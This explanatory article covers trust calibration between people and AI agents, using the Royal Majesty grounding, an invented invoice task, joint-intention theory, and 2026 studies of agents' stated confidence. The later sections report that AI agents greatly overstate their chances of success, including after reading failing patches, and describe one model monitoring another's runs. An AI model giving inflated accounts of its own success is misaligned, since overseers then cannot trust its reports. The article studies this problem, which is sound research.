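# Trust calibration in human-AI teams: signalling and re-planning when goals or confidence change

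## Trust, reliance and shared work: the basic terms

Trust calibration is the process of matching a person's trust in an automated system to the system's reliability. It matters most when the person and the system share a task and the person has to keep deciding which parts to leave to the system. Much of the older research concerns aircraft cockpits, ships' bridges and process plants. The same questions now arise with AI agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The goal, the conditions and the chance of success can all change partway through such a task, and each partner has to notice the change, tell the other and adjust.

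### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers on watch believed the ship was about 17 miles from that spot. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began the day before the grounding, when the cable to the GPS antenna separated about 52 minutes after the ship left port. The receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known point using the ship's speed and heading. The estimate did not account for drift. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off its track, but the autopilot kept steering by the estimated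 position, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its intended track.

The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high, marked its outgoing position data as invalid, and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm. But the officers were unlikely to hear the chirp because the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected an alarm to the switch. The autopilot came from a different manufacturer, whose designers had not programmed it to read the "invalid" marker.

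The officers seem to have relied on a different alarm. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud warning if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Earlier GPS faults had usually triggered that warning. This time both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The officers' hourly hand-plotted fixes could not reveal the error either, because the coordinates came from the GPS. An independent radio-navigation receiver on the bridge showed the correct position at the grounding site, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two.

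The reliability of the position data fell within the first hour or so of the voyage. The signal of that fall came at once, but in a form the crew missed. The crew's trust did not change until the ship was aground, more than 34 hours out of port. Before then, lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the route, then blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer did not act on these reports. He even told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track."

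*On Your Watch*, an article on bridge automation, objects to the NTSB's phrase "single-point catastrophic failure" and argues that accidents need several factors, none of them sufficient alone. The objection applies more to the phrase than to the findings, because the NTSB's statement of probable cause lists several factors: the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training by the cruise line, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. But the article is right to stress that the gap between believed and actual position grew slowly, which left many hours for somebody to catch it.

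### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, defines trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that an agent will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. "Agent" here includes people and any automation that acts on someone's behalf, so the term is broader than the AI agents described above.

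Reliance is the act of using the system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the person believes about it. Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with its effects. Workload, time pressure and the effort of switching a system on also affect whether people use it, so a definition that equates trust with use cannot separate trust from these other causes. For example, an operator may have no time to engage a controller they trust, or may rely on a system they think is poor because they face a deadline. In a review, Jonker, Tielman and their colleagues complain that AI research still has no single definition of appropriate trust.

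Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Over-trust exceeds that reliability, and under-trust (which Lee and See call distrust) falls short of it. Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for the corresponding failures in behaviour in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, which they say false alarms commonly cause. Abuse is when managers or designers automate a function without regard to how this affects the people left working with it. The Royal Majesty's officers misused the navigation system, and whoever placed the GPS receiver out of sight of the console contributed to that misuse.

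Over-trust tends to produce misuse and under-trust disuse, but neither link always holds. Disuse also tends to last because, as Lee and See point out, people learn what automation can do largely by relying on it. A person who stops using a system therefore stops collecting the evidence that might restore trust.

### An invented example: 400 invoices

In this invented example, an analyst and an AI agent have 400 supplier invoices to process, in 40 batches of ten. For each invoice, one of them must read off the supplier, amount and date, and assign the invoice to an accounting period using a cut-off date. The first 200 invoices (batches 1 to 20) are digital files, and the agent gets 95% of them right. The last 200 (batches 21 to 40) are scans of paper, and the agent gets 70% right. The analyst, working alone, gets 90% right on either kind.

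After batch 28 the analyst moves the cut-off date. By then the pair have finished 280 invoices, 80 of them scans, and 120 remain.

The job therefore changes in two ways. At batch 21 the conditions change and the agent becomes less reliable, but the analyst still wants the same thing. After batch 28 there is a goal change, which is a change in what the person wants once work has begun. This matters for trust because trust concerns the person's own goals. An agent that reads every scan perfectly but still sorts by the old date is now unreliable for the analyst's purpose. The old date was already part of the pair's common ground (what partners know, and know that they share), but the new date becomes part of it only when the analyst tells the agent.

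### Right on average, wrong for the case at hand

The agent gets 190 digital invoices and 140 scans right, which is 330 out of 400, or 82.5%. Suppose the analyst expects the agent to succeed 82.5% of the time on any invoice. This trust is perfectly calibrated on average over the job, but it is 12.5 points too low for each digital invoice and 12.5 points too high for each scan.

Lee and See use three terms to describe how precisely trust matches a system's capability. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function or mode rather than to the whole system. Temporal specificity means that trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, including when a change in the situation makes the system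 better or worse. People can make at least some of these distinctions. In process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

The trust of the Royal Majesty's officers lacked temporal specificity. The NTSB suggests that three and a half years of reliable service may have persuaded them that they didn't need a second source of position. That was a sound judgement of the GPS over those years, but it did not cover a receiver that had lost its antenna. The invoice analyst faces a milder version of this problem at batch 21, because 95% accuracy over the first twenty batches is not evidence of how well the system will handle scans.

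### When a person relies on the system, and when they should

People decide whether to hand over a task by comparing their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves. Studies that Lee and See review found that operators tended to prefer manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automation when the reverse was true. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers' trust and reliance fell further in a city they knew than in one they did not.

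Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, put the comparison into symbols:

- P_auto is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, in other words its reliability.
- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto.
- P_man is the probability that the user succeeds when doing the task by hand.
- P̂_man is the user's own estimate of P_man, which is self-confidence.

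A person relies on the agent when P_trust > P̂_man. A person ought to rely on it when P_auto > P_man. Reliance goes wrong when the two comparisons point in opposite directions:

Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man, although P_man > P_auto.

Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man, although P_man < P_auto.

In the second comparison, the agent's 95% accuracy on digital files is higher than the analyst's 90%, so the analyst should rely on it. On scans the agent's accuracy is only 70%, so the analyst should take over. This division of labour gets 190 + 180 = 370 invoices right. If the analyst keeps the digital files and does everything by hand, the total is 360, ten fewer. If the analyst fails to take back the scans and the agent does everything, the total is 330, forty fewer. An analyst who uses the agent's average accuracy of 82.5% compares it with a self-confidence of 90%, does all the work by hand and gets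 ten fewer invoices right.

Okamura and Yamada, who tested these definitions in a drone simulator, chose them because nobody can observe P_trust directly. A user's choice to rely on the agent shows that P_trust exceeds P̂_man, even if neither value is known, so a designer only has to estimate which of P_man and P_auto is larger. However, the inequalities do not match the plain meaning of over-trust. An analyst who thinks the agent gets 85% of scans right overestimates it but still takes over, and the framework does not classify this as a problem. Another analyst knows that the agent gets 70% right but wrongly believes that their own accuracy is 60%. This analyst leaves the scans to the agent, which the framework classifies as over-trust even though their trust in the agent is accurate. A detected mismatch therefore shows that the reliance is mistaken, but not whether the person has misjudged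 the system or themselves. People may misjudge themselves. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

The rule also treats all errors as equally serious and ignores how much time the person needs. If the analyst has time for only 100 of the scans before the deadline, they should do those and leave the other 100 to the agent, for a total of 350. The analyst is then right to rely on the agent for those remaining scans despite not trusting it much. Reliance can also be partial, which a choice between "agent" and "person" leaves out. For example, the analyst might keep the agent's output and check only the amounts.

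### Calibrated trust and calibrated confidence

"Calibration" has a second meaning in machine learning that is easy to confuse with a person's calibrated trust. A system's confidence calibration is the agreement between its stated confidence (the probability of success it reports for an answer, a step or a whole task) and the share of cases that actually succeed. Either kind of calibration can be good while the other is bad. The Royal Majesty's officers trusted the GPS data even though the receiver had correctly marked it as invalid. An analyst who has watched an overconfident agent for long enough can learn to discount its figures and so develop well-calibrated trust.

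The usual measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes in each bin the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of correct cases, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average stated confidence|

Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence for every digital invoice and 90% for every scan. The gap between accuracy and confidence is zero in the digital bin and |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20 in the scan bin. Each bin holds half the invoices, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10, where zero would be perfect. The choice of bins matters because errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall in the same bin.

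Discrimination is how well the scores separate good answers from bad ones, and a low ECE does not guarantee it. Researchers commonly measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct invoices have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The correct invoice has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a correct invoice with a wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an agent can overstate its confidence in every answer and keep the same AUROC.

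Here are three ways in which the invoice agent might report its confidence, with its actual accuracy unchanged:

| Stated for digital files | Stated for scans | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 0 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 82.5% | 82.5% | 0 | 0.50 |

Even the scores in the top row reach only 0.72, because the 60 misread scans have the same score as the 140 read correctly. They are still good enough for the analyst's decision. An analyst who takes the scores at face value and compares them with a self-confidence of 90% hands over the digital files, takes back the scans and gets 370 invoices right. With the scores in the middle row, the analyst and the AI appear tied on the scans, so the analyst has no reason to step in. With the scores in the bottom row, every invoice appears to need manual work, although the ECE is zero.

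## Agreeing before the work starts on what each partner must announce

The agent sees the scans first, and the invoice analyst can take them back only after learning that they have begun. After batch 28, only the analyst knows that the cut-off date has moved. Each partner has information that the other needs but has no reason to ask for. Logicians and researchers who study human teamwork have both tried to define what partners should tell each other at such moments. The analyst and the agent can agree on most of this before they start on the first invoice.

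### Joint intentions: no leaving without notice

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with an example of two drivers in a convoy. A leads, and B follows until B recognises the way home. Even if each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this, the convoy can still break up. If A realises that they don't know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. The mere possibility that one driver has given up can also lead the other to leave. When A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

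The remedy is a stricter definition of commitment. Let p be the goal and q the reason for pursuing it. Partners x and y are jointly committed to p when three things hold:

- They mutually believe that p is not yet true. (Each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.)
- They mutually believe that both want p to become true.
- They mutually believe that each has at least a "weak goal" of p, and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that p is impossible, or that q no longer holds.

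With BEL for belief, MB for mutual belief, ◇ for "at some point" and □ for "always", x's weak goal is:

WG(x, y, p) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)] ∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))] ∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]

In words, x is still trying to bring p about, thinks p is done and wants both partners to know it, or thinks p is impossible and wants both partners to know that. Levesque and colleagues prove that a partner who privately reaches one of the last two conclusions replaces the commitment to p with a commitment to make p's status mutually believed, which lasts until the other partner knows. The definition therefore predicts that this partner will communicate. Each partner can also work without watching the other, since the other will speak up if the work has become pointless.

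The analyst's new cut-off date falls under q, because the reason for sorting by the old date no longer applies. The commitment to the old date ends only when both partners believe this. So an agent that hasn't been told is right to keep using the old date, and an analyst who doesn't tell it is at fault.

The definition fits batch 21 less well, because the agent can still process scans, only with more errors. The goal is neither achieved nor impossible, so the definition doesn't require the agent to announce anything. The theory also assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief, and that a partner who judges a goal impossible never changes their mind. An agent that reports a missing file and finds it an hour later violates the second assumption.

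Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe the arrangement as a trade in which partners accept some overhead in return for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. Researchers disagree about how much overhead is needed. Friedenberg and Halpern, in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, give an example of what looks like joint behaviour without common belief, which researchers had long treated as necessary. They also offer weaker variants of common belief that can produce joint behaviour. This helps the invoice pair, who in practice will exchange one message and one acknowledgement and then get on with the work.

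### The Basic Compact and common ground

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets out broader duties. It builds on the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation and draws on relay races, motorway driving and football coaching. Its "Basic Compact" is a usually unspoken agreement to take part in joint work and carry the duties that come with it. Partners give way on some of their own short-term goals, keep their actions predictable, acknowledge signals, tell the others before dropping out, and try to detect and repair any loss of common ground. The last duty applies to batch 21, because the analyst's understanding of the job is out of date even though the goal hasn't changed.

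For a message to be useful, the receiver must attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it and then act on it. Klein and colleagues point out that someone who acts on a message has probably read it, but a sender can't assume that a sent message has been read. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty sent its signal, but the officers never attended to it.

In the failure that Klein and colleagues consider most typical, one partner wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't realize they ought to know it, so they don't ask, and the first partner takes their silence as confirmation.

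They illustrate it with a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and rerouted the plane, with the agreement of the captain and the first air traffic control centre. The next centre rejected the new route and restored the original one. The captain accepted this, assuming that the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other planes, thought the matter was settled. The plane circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them. The invoice pair could fail in the same way if the analyst changed the date in a shared spreadsheet and assumed from the agent's lack of questions that it had noticed.

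The receiver can guard against misunderstanding by reporting back what they understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use "grounding" to mean establishing that the other person has understood, and note that its form varies with the purpose of the exchange. In *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, Levesque derives confirmations and requests for clarification from the joint intention itself.

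Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back helps much in general. In one case, an assistant who was asked to pass on a "presentation" sent the slides without the exercise handouts. She would have described in detail what she was sending only if she had been unsure, and then she would have asked. They argue that it would have helped her to know the purpose, which was for a colleague to run the same session elsewhere. A message about the cut-off date should therefore give the reason for the change. I would still keep the restatement for an AI agent, because it takes the agent almost no effort and the analyst can check a date at a glance.

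The evidence behind these duties comes from incidents and observation in human teams, and it may not apply to software. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 70 researchers, whose most common complaint was that there is too little theory of human-AI interaction. They note that AI systems lack the reputations, role expectations and accountability that help people make sense of a colleague's mistakes. They also cite classic studies in which groups focused on what everyone already knew and neglected what only one member knew. Human teams can often leave the compact unspoken, but an analyst and an agent need to write it down because they have little shared custom.

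Klein and colleagues name three requirements for coordination: predictability, common ground and directability, which is the ability to change what a partner is doing as conditions and priorities change. They treat observability, or being able to see the state of the work, as a basis for common ground. For the invoices, the analyst should be able to see which cut-off date the agent is using, expect it to flag the same kinds of problem every time, and change the date halfway through the run. An agent that reads its instructions only at the start, then works through all 40 batches, is not directable, even if it reports clearly.

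### When a message is worth sending

Announcing everything would defeat the purpose of agreeing on what to announce. Klein and colleagues list the burdens of coordination, including waiting, the effort of handovers, and work wasted before everyone hears of a change of direction. Interruptions are also risky, as in the aviation accidents they cite, where controllers' requests interrupted a pilot's checklist and led to missed steps. But partners who signal less make a breakdown more likely.

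A simple comparison captures the trade-off. A message is worth sending when:

probability that the partner doesn't know × cost of their not knowing > cost of the message

Suppose that one invoice in ten falls between the old cut-off date and the new one, and that correcting a wrong accounting period takes five minutes. If the agent does not receive the new date, it will put 12 of the remaining 120 invoices in the wrong period, and correcting them will take an hour. Even if the analyst has edited the instruction file and there is a 90% chance that the agent will pick up the edit, the expected correction time is six minutes, so a one-minute message is clearly worth sending. A note after each batch is unnecessary because a counter on the screen already shows when a batch is finished.

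Partners can also signal a change through their actions. Drivers pump their brakes to warn the car behind, and an agent that moves every scan into a folder marked "for checking" shows what it intends. But partners can misread actions, as in the convoy example. If the agent only slows down at batch 21, the analyst could assume the server is busy.

### What happened when people reviewed an agent's plan

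An agent can also announce its whole plan at the start and let the person correct it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 crowd workers and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. Each participant worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or override each action, some could do both, and the rest only watched.

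Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted a participant's trust judgment as calibrated if they trusted a plan rated 5 for quality, the top rating, or distrusted a plan rated lower.

| User's part in the work | Participants | Calibrated trust in the plan | Plan quality (1–5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 0.51 | 3.8 | 54% |
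| Execution only | 64 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Planning only | 61 | 0.50 | 3.6 | 47% |
| Planning and execution | 60 | 0.50 | 3.7 | 56% |

Involvement did not improve calibration on average, and the differences in correct results were not statistically significant. Three of the six original plans were sound and three were flawed, so a person who trusted all of them would score 0.50. The results for individual tasks suggest that many participants did roughly that, since calibrated trust was between 0.75 and 0.97 on the sound plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed ones.

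He and colleagues think the flawed plans misled people because they were plausible. The plans were logically structured, clear, and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it dropped the second transaction. None of the participants who couldn't edit the plan got a correct result, and 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. The tutorial had explained the rule, but the plan still seemed fine to anyone who forgot it.

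Editing could also do harm. The original plan for the alarm task was sound, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own. When users edited the plan before the agent executed it alone, success fell to 75%. Taking part in the execution helped most with the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. It raised success from 6% to 23% when the agent had planned alone. User involvement also raised mental workload and lowered people's confidence in the plan or the execution.

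The trust scores need careful interpretation because the question was about outcomes, but the scoring was based on the plan's quality. The credit card plan was rated 3, so trusting it counted as a mistake, yet the agent working alone completed that task correctly 78% of the time. Trusting the trip plan counted as calibrated, although that plan nearly always led to a wrong result. The scores are therefore a better measure of whether people noticed flaws in a plan than of whether they could predict success. A separate measure of trust in the execution result avoids this problem, and involvement in execution had no significant effect on that measure either. The high-risk tasks were also the ones with flawed plans, so the study can't separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality.

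Participants could not revise the plan once execution had begun, even if they saw that a step was missing. He and colleagues suggest letting people fix the plan and the execution together, and showing the predicted action beside each step. For the invoice pair, this means the analyst's initial approval of a plan is weak evidence that the plan is right, and either partner must be able to reopen it.

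### A starting agreement for the invoices

The agreement below applies these ideas to the invented example. The last column gives the basis for each term.

| Term | For the invoices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and reason | Put each invoice in the right accounting period, so that the month's accounts are complete | Cases from human teams (Klein and colleagues) |
| Limits | The agent drafts entries but does not post them or change supplier records | Proposal for this example |
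| Who decides | The analyst sets the cut-off date and decides who reads the scans; the agent chooses the order within a batch | Proposal, drawing on directability |
| Agent announces | A new file type, three or more failed checks in a batch, a missing file, the end of the job | Logic (Levesque and colleagues) for completion and impossibility; human teams for the rest |
| Analyst announces | A new cut-off date or deadline, taking back a batch, stopping work | Logic and cases from human teams |
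| Reopening the plan | Either partner may do so between batches | Suggested by the study of He and colleagues, but not tested there |

The list names the file type as well as failed checks because the file type is visible at once, while errors take longer to show a change. If the agent's checks catch every misreading, a digital batch has about a 1% chance of three or more failures, and a batch of scans has a 62% chance. If failed checks were the only trigger, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm over the first 20 digital batches, and the first batch of scans would pass without an announcement more than a third of the time.

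When one of these events occurs, the partner who notices it sends a change message with five fields. Here are the two that the job needs:

| Field | From the agent, at batch 21 | From the analyst, after batch 28 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The invoices are now scans | The cut-off date is five days earlier |
| Evidence | All ten files are images; three totals do not match their line items | An email from the finance manager, who is closing the accounts early |
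| Effect on the plan | More errors are likely in batches 21 to 40 | The remaining 120 invoices need the new date; some of the 280 finished ones may be in the wrong period |
| Decision needed | Should the analyst take over the scans, or check the agent's drafts? | The agent must restate the new date and list the finished invoices affected |
| Default if no reply | The agent continues, but marks every scan as unchecked | The analyst pauses the agent before batch 29 |

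The default matters because silence is ambiguous. The theory of joint intentions allows for a default, since Levesque and colleagues note that the condition q can include an expiry date, so that partners agree in advance when a commitment lapses. A good default is also easy to undo, which is true of marking a draft but may not be true of posting a payment. When the agent should ask, and how long it should wait, is a separate problem.

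*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different format as part of its HMS-HI framework. Every AI agent that finishes a task must submit a packet with its answer, its confidence, its rationale and pointers to its evidence. The person accepts or rejects the answer, chooses a reason from a list (such as "outdated data" or "lacks context") and adds a correction. The packet suits the review of a single invoice, but it would serve the analyst poorly at batch 21 because it has no field for the effect on the remaining work, the decision required or what happens without a reply. Its confidence figure is also useful only if the analyst can believe it. The structured reply is worth borrowing, because the agent learns much more from "outdated data" than from a bare rejection.

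Melih and colleagues report large benefits in a simulated chemical spill, in which teams of three experts worked with five AI agents. Average casualties were 31.5 with the full framework and 119.5 without the packets and structured replies. But the study had only six participants, and because the researchers removed the packets and replies together, the comparison can't show which of them helped. The researchers also label their figure of response times a "placeholder". Their format is better read as a proposal than as a tested design, as is the five-field change message, which hasn't been tried with people in any of these studies.

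## How far an AI system's stated confidence can be relied on during a task

Suppose the invoice agent attaches "97%" to a scan. The analyst can act on that figure only if they know what the probability refers to and how often such figures turn out to be right. In studies of agents published in 2026, confidence figures reported during a task performed poorly. Figures reported at the end did better in some settings but were hardly better than chance in others.

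### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the agent to report a number from 0 to 100 with each action or answer.

Researchers can also estimate a language model's confidence from token probabilities. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can turn these probabilities into a score such as entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. But entropy can be low because the wording is predictable, even when an agent is reporting a wrong total.

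Another option is to run the agent on the same task several times and see how often the answers agree. Eight runs take eight times as much compute as one, and the method needs finished answers, so it can't be used to spot a problem partway through a single run. The runs can also agree on a wrong answer. If a smudged 3 looks like an 8, every run may read it as an 8.

An agent's stated confidence may refer to the current step or to the whole task, and accurate figures for each step don't guarantee an accurate figure for the task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this with a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. A task has two steps, each step succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly reports 50% for each. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole task, which is right if the steps are independent. With the same accurate step figures, however, the task succeeds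 50% of the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, and never succeeds if one step succeeds exactly when the other fails.

If an agent has a 70% chance of reading each scan correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that a batch of ten has no errors is 0.70¹⁰, or about 3%. If each batch came from one supplier, and the agent could read either all or none of that supplier's scans, the chance would be 70%.

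### Weak signals halfway, better ones at the end

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, measured how confidence signals change over a run (one attempt at a task). They needed access to token probabilities, so they used five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The agents could search the web and open pages, up to 80 times per run. They answered questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, from its Chinese counterpart, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried each question eight times and reported its confidence with every search or page visit.

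Confidence stated at the end of a task had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 pairings of model and benchmark. Token probabilities generally did worse. Agreement between runs came closer to stated confidence, and one measure of agreement beat it on Humanity's Last Exam for both models tested. Halfway through the run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% progress all were still below 0.70. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

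| Stated confidence | Halfway | At completion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Mean confidence | 77% | 65% |
| Actual success of these runs | 31% | 31% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Share of runs below 90% confidence that failed | 64% | 88% |
| Share of failures with confidence below 90% | 96% | 76% |

A rule that flags every run below 90% confidence is nearly useless at the halfway point because it flags almost every run. It catches almost all the failures, but the flagged runs fail barely more often than runs in general. At completion the same rule is informative, even though stated confidence is still far too high. In both columns, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the gap between mean confidence and the actual success rate, so no bin was underconfident.

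Part of the gap between 77% and 31% may come from the main prompt, which asked how likely the current step was to return valuable information. A run can contain many useful searches and still end in a wrong answer. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts about the final answer, with one model on two of the benchmarks. Both showed the same weak prediction early on and the same sharp rise near the end, so the wording affects the AUROC result less than it affects the size of the overconfidence.

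The number of steps an agent has taken can be as informative as its stated confidence. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. An invoice agent that always reports 82.5% confidence is similarly uninformative, because the figure doesn't distinguish one case from another. Lin and colleagues also found that pooling all points of a run hid overconfidence that appeared only late, so they recommend measuring calibration at separate checkpoints.

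### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute much of the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons its current line of search and starts another. In one BrowseComp question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It switched to the Nobel clue (60%), then combined the clues (55%), which led it to Francis L. Bartels. It finished with 95% confidence. Its confidence was lowest during the search that led to the answer, so a supervisor who intervened at that point would have stopped a run that was going to succeed.

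To count switches, the researchers searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% on the Chinese version and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. The search missed about a quarter of the switches identified by human annotators, so these shares are probably too low. Before the last switch in a run, confidence had almost no correlation with success (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The pattern held within groups of easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

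But the steps after the last switch are also the closest to the answer, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of settling on a path from that of having nearly finished. The comparison also doesn't help during a run, because nobody knows then whether the latest switch will be the last.

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of responding to low stated confidence. One method interrupted the agent whenever its confidence fell below 80% and made it reflect and re-plan. The other let the run finish and, if the final confidence was below 90%, restarted the agent from scratch with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten runs in all. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks. The researchers argue that restarting did better because acting on confidence partway through interrupts many runs that would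 have succeeded, and because the agents were already changing direction without help.

The experiment tested one method of each kind, so it doesn't show that every intervention midway is a mistake. Restarting also works well here because a failed web search has no lasting effects, whereas an agent that has already posted 100 payments can't just start again.

Patterns in an agent's behaviour may give earlier warning than its stated confidence. In a small test on BrowseComp, Li and colleagues used one model to monitor another's runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's judgement had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At completion, the agent's stated confidence did better, at 0.93 against 0.81. This gives some support for the term in the invoice pair's starting agreement that requires the agent to report failed checks,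 since these are observable and don't depend on how confident the agent is.

### Why coding agents gave a different result

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), found that AI agents' estimates of success gave little useful signal, even at the end of the work. The study used three models that were current at the start of 2026 and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after the first agent had produced a patch (a proposed change to the code). The second agent could read files but couldn't run code.

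| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For all three models, the estimate made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the one made afterwards, even though it was based on less information. One task was to expose a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The estimate beforehand was 45%, with a correct warning that the agent might not have the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

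None of these differences was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Reading the patch therefore brought no detectable benefit, but the data do not establish that it did harm.

A fall in Claude's stated confidence during a task was not a reliable sign that the run would fail. Its mean estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below the true success rate. The estimate fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed.

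Task type doesn't explain why these scores are so much lower than those of Li and colleagues, who also tested three of their models on 89 command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.0. On these tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66–0.78 halfway through and 0.79–0.87 at completion. The halfway scores are higher than those for web research, which Li and colleagues suggest is because commands change files and so make it harder to change direction. Their agents did switch paths in fewer runs (50%, against 87% on BrowseComp). Task type therefore seems to affect how early confidence becomes informative, but that effect should have given the coding agents on SWE-bench Pro better scores, and their scores were worse.

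The way researchers obtained the estimates is a more likely cause. Using a separate estimator can't be the whole reason, because one of Li and colleagues' alternative prompts also used a separate call to the model, and the sharp late rise still appeared. That call included the record of the run, whereas Kaddour and colleagues gave their final reviewer only the task, the patch and the changed code. The reviewer therefore didn't see the errors and test results that an agent meets while working. This missing information would explain the low scores at the end. It explains the partway scores less well, because the estimating agent had the run so far and still scored only 0.49 to 0.64. The models and benchmarks also differed, and neither study gave the same coding runs to both kinds of estimator, so the cause remains uncertain.

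A confidence figure for a finished invoice is most like the completion figures, because each invoice is a short task with its own end. A forecast at batch 5 of how the whole job will turn out is more like the halfway figures and deserves much less weight. This is an inference, since none of these benchmarks consisted of reading scans.

### Attempts to improve the estimates

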